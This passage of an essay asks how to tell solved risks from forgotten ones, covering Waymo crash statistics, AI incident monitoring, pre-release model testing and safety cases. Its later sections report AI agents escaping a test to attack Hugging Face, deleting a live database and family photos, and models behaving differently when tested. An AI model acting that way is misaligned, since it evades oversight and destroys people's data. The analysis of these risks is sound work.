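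The table applies these tests to the earlier cases. The grades are rough, and some are open to argument.

| Case | Constant-effort indicator | Known mechanism | Comparison with places that did less | Survives withdrawal | Advance criteria, outside judges | Monitoring continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout after 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Not tried | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war after 1963 | No | Partly | No | Not tried | No | Partly |
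| Gene splicing with ordinary strains | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Models only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 bug | No | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | No | No |
| Tuberculosis in New York, 1978 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Malaria in Sri Lanka, 1963 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of tests a problem passes is a poor guide to whether it has been solved. Tuberculosis in New York passed three in 1978, with an honest count, drugs that cured the disease and a health department that kept counting, yet the disease came back. The year 2000 bug passed fewer, but most of its repairs were permanent. The ozone layer does well on every test except withdrawal, because its repair depends on countries continuing to obey the treaty.

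### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars no longer stand out among AI risks as they once did. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that since 2023, the AI Incident Database has recorded more incidents linked to deepfake video than to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Self-driving cars are a good case for telling a solved problem from a forgotten one because American companies must report the cars' crashes to the federal government, and the cars can be compared with human drivers.

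The standard for judging whether a problem has been solved has to be a rate rather than a total. Accidents in Los Angeles involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, tripled in 2025 while its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so the cars must have driven more than three times as far.

The best independent evidence is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Its researchers read reports of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The researchers could have been too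 lenient, but they would have had to miss about 139 reportable crashes for the two rates to be equal. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, which makes their crash rate look lower than it is.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and more flattering:

| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | What they counted | Waymo's rate against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million, 2021–24 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
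| The insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |

A company that reports on its own safety has an interest in appearing safe. In Waymo's favour, it uses crash reports that it must file by law and lets anyone download the data. Journals have also published its method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. But reviewers who check the method can't verify the mileage themselves.

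Most of the room for argument is in the human benchmark. Waymo raises its benchmark for injuries on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company also adjusts the benchmark because its taxis spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more often. San Francisco shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Waymo puts its injury crashes there 90% below the human rate, while IIHS found police-reportable crashes only 35% lower, according to Collision Repair Mag. These are different kinds of crash in different years, so both figures could be right, but anyone who quotes 90% as the safety gain is choosing the most favourable one. (IIHS also found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human one in Austin. That means little, because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles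 there, far enough for a human driver to have perhaps two reportable crashes.)

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in Swiss Re's comparison, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars with driver-assistance features, which partly answers the objection. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

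Injury figures for driverless taxis are harder to interpret because a taxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found in federal reports that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. Excluding empty vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. They make the crashes look less serious but don't change how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat. Its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is 82% below the human rate, the same reduction as for injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of its advantage.

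Jang also provides some evidence of a mechanism. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path each made up about half or less of their usual share among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, another driver usually hit the driverless car. This is what one would expect without drunk, speeding or distracted driving. The federal data can also mislead, however. Companies tow any car that can't restart its driving software, so counting towed cars makes minor crashes look serious.

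### What the crash figures leave out

The record is mainly Waymo's. Other companies must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could count 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but could not tell whether that was a lot. Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, which shows how much the official data depend on companies' honesty. Uber had suspended its tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a woman in Arizona, and it later sold the business. These withdrawals removed whatever danger the cars posed without making them any safer. They also mean that a good average for the cars on the road today may partly reflect which companies are left.

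Waymo's comparisons cover only city streets. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May over the same fault, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and made corrections. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, which is why a crash rate would not have included them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that by 20 November the company had halted freeway driving across the country and was still working on a remedy.

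School buses are a similar case. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses that were letting children on or off. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later because most of the known violations had happened after the change. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation count, like a crash count, needs to be compared with how often the cars were in a position to commit a violation. Human error can also contribute to violations. In one case in Austin, the car drove past the bus after a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to its question, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles passed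 the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers probably do badly too, but nobody has published a rate for them.

The cars can thus be much safer than people on average while still having a dangerous fault. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, the head of an association of state road-safety offices, who wants people to judge the cars by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video". That advice is sound for judging average safety but would serve a road crew badly, because a few recordings of cars in a closed lane can reveal a fault years before it shows up in an injury rate.

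It is also unclear whether Waymo reduces deaths. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have about three over the distance Waymo has covered. A difference of one or two from that number could easily be chance, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths. It has also driven very little in snow. No one has tested whether the safety gain would last with fewer remote workers, or how well the record of earlier software predicts that of the next version.

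There is strong evidence, including an outside check, of a real improvement in injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it doesn't cover freeways or other companies. Monitoring may also fall behind. IIHS concluded that the federal system can't adequately track a large expansion of driverless vehicles, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

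### Reading incident records like disease reports

Most AI harms have no measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars, so analysts rely on news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested how well such reports track harms from self-driving cars by comparing the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California. The two were barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. In more than half of the months, the database had no incidents even though companies reported at least one collision.

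The researchers borrowed a remedy from disease surveillance, which has always had to work with patchy reports. They proposed six phases for a type of harm:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

In the first phase nobody has seen the harm, but the researchers caution that this does not show it is absent. Experts decide on the phase after a statistical model corrects for late reports, public interest and the amount of use. The scheme is useful because it separates a harm that people have brought under control from one that has merely become normal.

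The distinction between a solved problem and a forgotten one turned out to be the hardest to make. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that risk rose in March 2022 and was still high 43 months later. Under their six-phase rules, the harm counted as endemic and mitigated because it was drifting slightly downwards. The researchers overruled this and called it unmitigated, since no one had shown that any measure was reducing it. They were probably right, but they based the final classification on expert judgment about the mechanism, not on the incident data.

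The effort put into finding incidents also changes. The AI Incident Database gained 109 entries between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says many were older events, some of which he found through targeted searches of Balkan news. Adding older events improves the database but makes the number of new entries useless for measuring a trend. Companies could supply steadier figures, but the European Union and California require them to report only the most serious incidents. Booth notes that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an AI developer whom nobody could identify, so even a strict reporting law would miss many scams.

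### Tests of AI models before release

Deepfakes and scams already have victims, so people could in principle measure whether those harms are falling. For rarer dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control, most of the evidence comes from tests on the models.

With each major model, AI companies publish a system card, which describes what the model can do, which dangerous requests it refuses and how it behaved in trials. These cards give the public far more detail than it had a few years ago. But the company chooses the tests and often changes them between models, because newer models outgrow the old ones. A fall in some bad behaviour from one card to the next may therefore reflect a new test. A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a filter that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests would still let through 1,000 in every million.

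Independent evaluations remove some of the conflict of interest. METR and the British and American government institutes test models they didn't build, and METR could examine what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. However, evaluators usually depend on the company for access and have limited time. If they fail to make a model do something dangerous, that shows only that one team failed with the methods it had, while criminals can keep trying for months after release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about 100 experts and backed by more than 30 governments, warned that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a system's risks in use.

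Evaluators can run one of the six tests more safely than health officials could, by switching off a model's safeguards in a closed setting and seeing what it does. If the dangerous behaviour returns, the safeguards were holding it back, much as spraying held back malaria, and anyone who steals the model or finds a way around them gets the dangerous version. If the behaviour doesn't return, either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

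A safety case is meant to assemble such evidence into a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with support for each step. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. A critic can then dispute a specific step instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general. Waymo prepares a safety case for its driving system, and its crash figures later show whether the argument was right. A safety case about catastrophic harm from an AI agent can be argued just as carefully, but there are no frequent, smaller catastrophes to check it against.

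Some companies have also set criteria in advance for when a model would be too dangerous to release or develop further. These commitments are the closest thing AI has to smallpox certification, but the company usually writes the criteria, judges whether they have been met and can change them later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. An outside commission with the power to demand further investigation would be a much better judge.

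### Hazards that have not happened

Suppose someone claims to have solved the problem of AI systems escaping human control on a catastrophic scale. No such disaster had happened before the solution, and none has happened since. No country with weaker safeguards has had one either, so there is nothing to compare. Withdrawing the safeguards in the real world to test them would be reckless. Researchers may understand why a safeguard should work, but they can't check their prediction against a fall in harm. Advance criteria and continued monitoring are therefore the only two tests that anyone could fully meet today.

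A sceptic can correctly reply that the same lack of events leaves the alarm unproven. A problem that never existed would also fail most of these tests, so failing them shows that nobody has demonstrated a solution, not that there was a problem to solve. The probability example left out this possibility because it started with a real problem.

Years without a disaster are some evidence that the risk is low. If one view puts the chance of disaster at 5% a year and another puts it near zero, ten years without a disaster are only about 60% as likely on the first view as on the second (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone who started with even odds between the two views should then give the first about 37%. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and on that view the quiet years so far are very weak evidence of safety. They may be right, but unless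 they say how capable those systems must be, their prediction is as hard to refute as Grady and Castro's undated forecast that fear would fade.

Examining smaller failures is the best way to make progress on this disagreement. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get out of a test and attack a real company without being asked to, so that risk can no longer be dismissed as speculation. Atherton lists more mundane cases, including an agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a test version, and another that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs. The sceptic can fairly object that none of this shows that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. Investigators traced the July attack within days, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder may be more like a clumsy employee than a system escaping human control.

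Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents do such things per million tasks they attempt. The companies hold those figures, just as Waymo holds its mileage. If the companies published the figures, with a fixed definition of a failure and an outside auditor, people could see whether agents were becoming more reliable or just more numerous. The rate would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because the worst failures may have different causes from the common ones. Each side could still say beforehand what rate, or what single incident, would change its mind.
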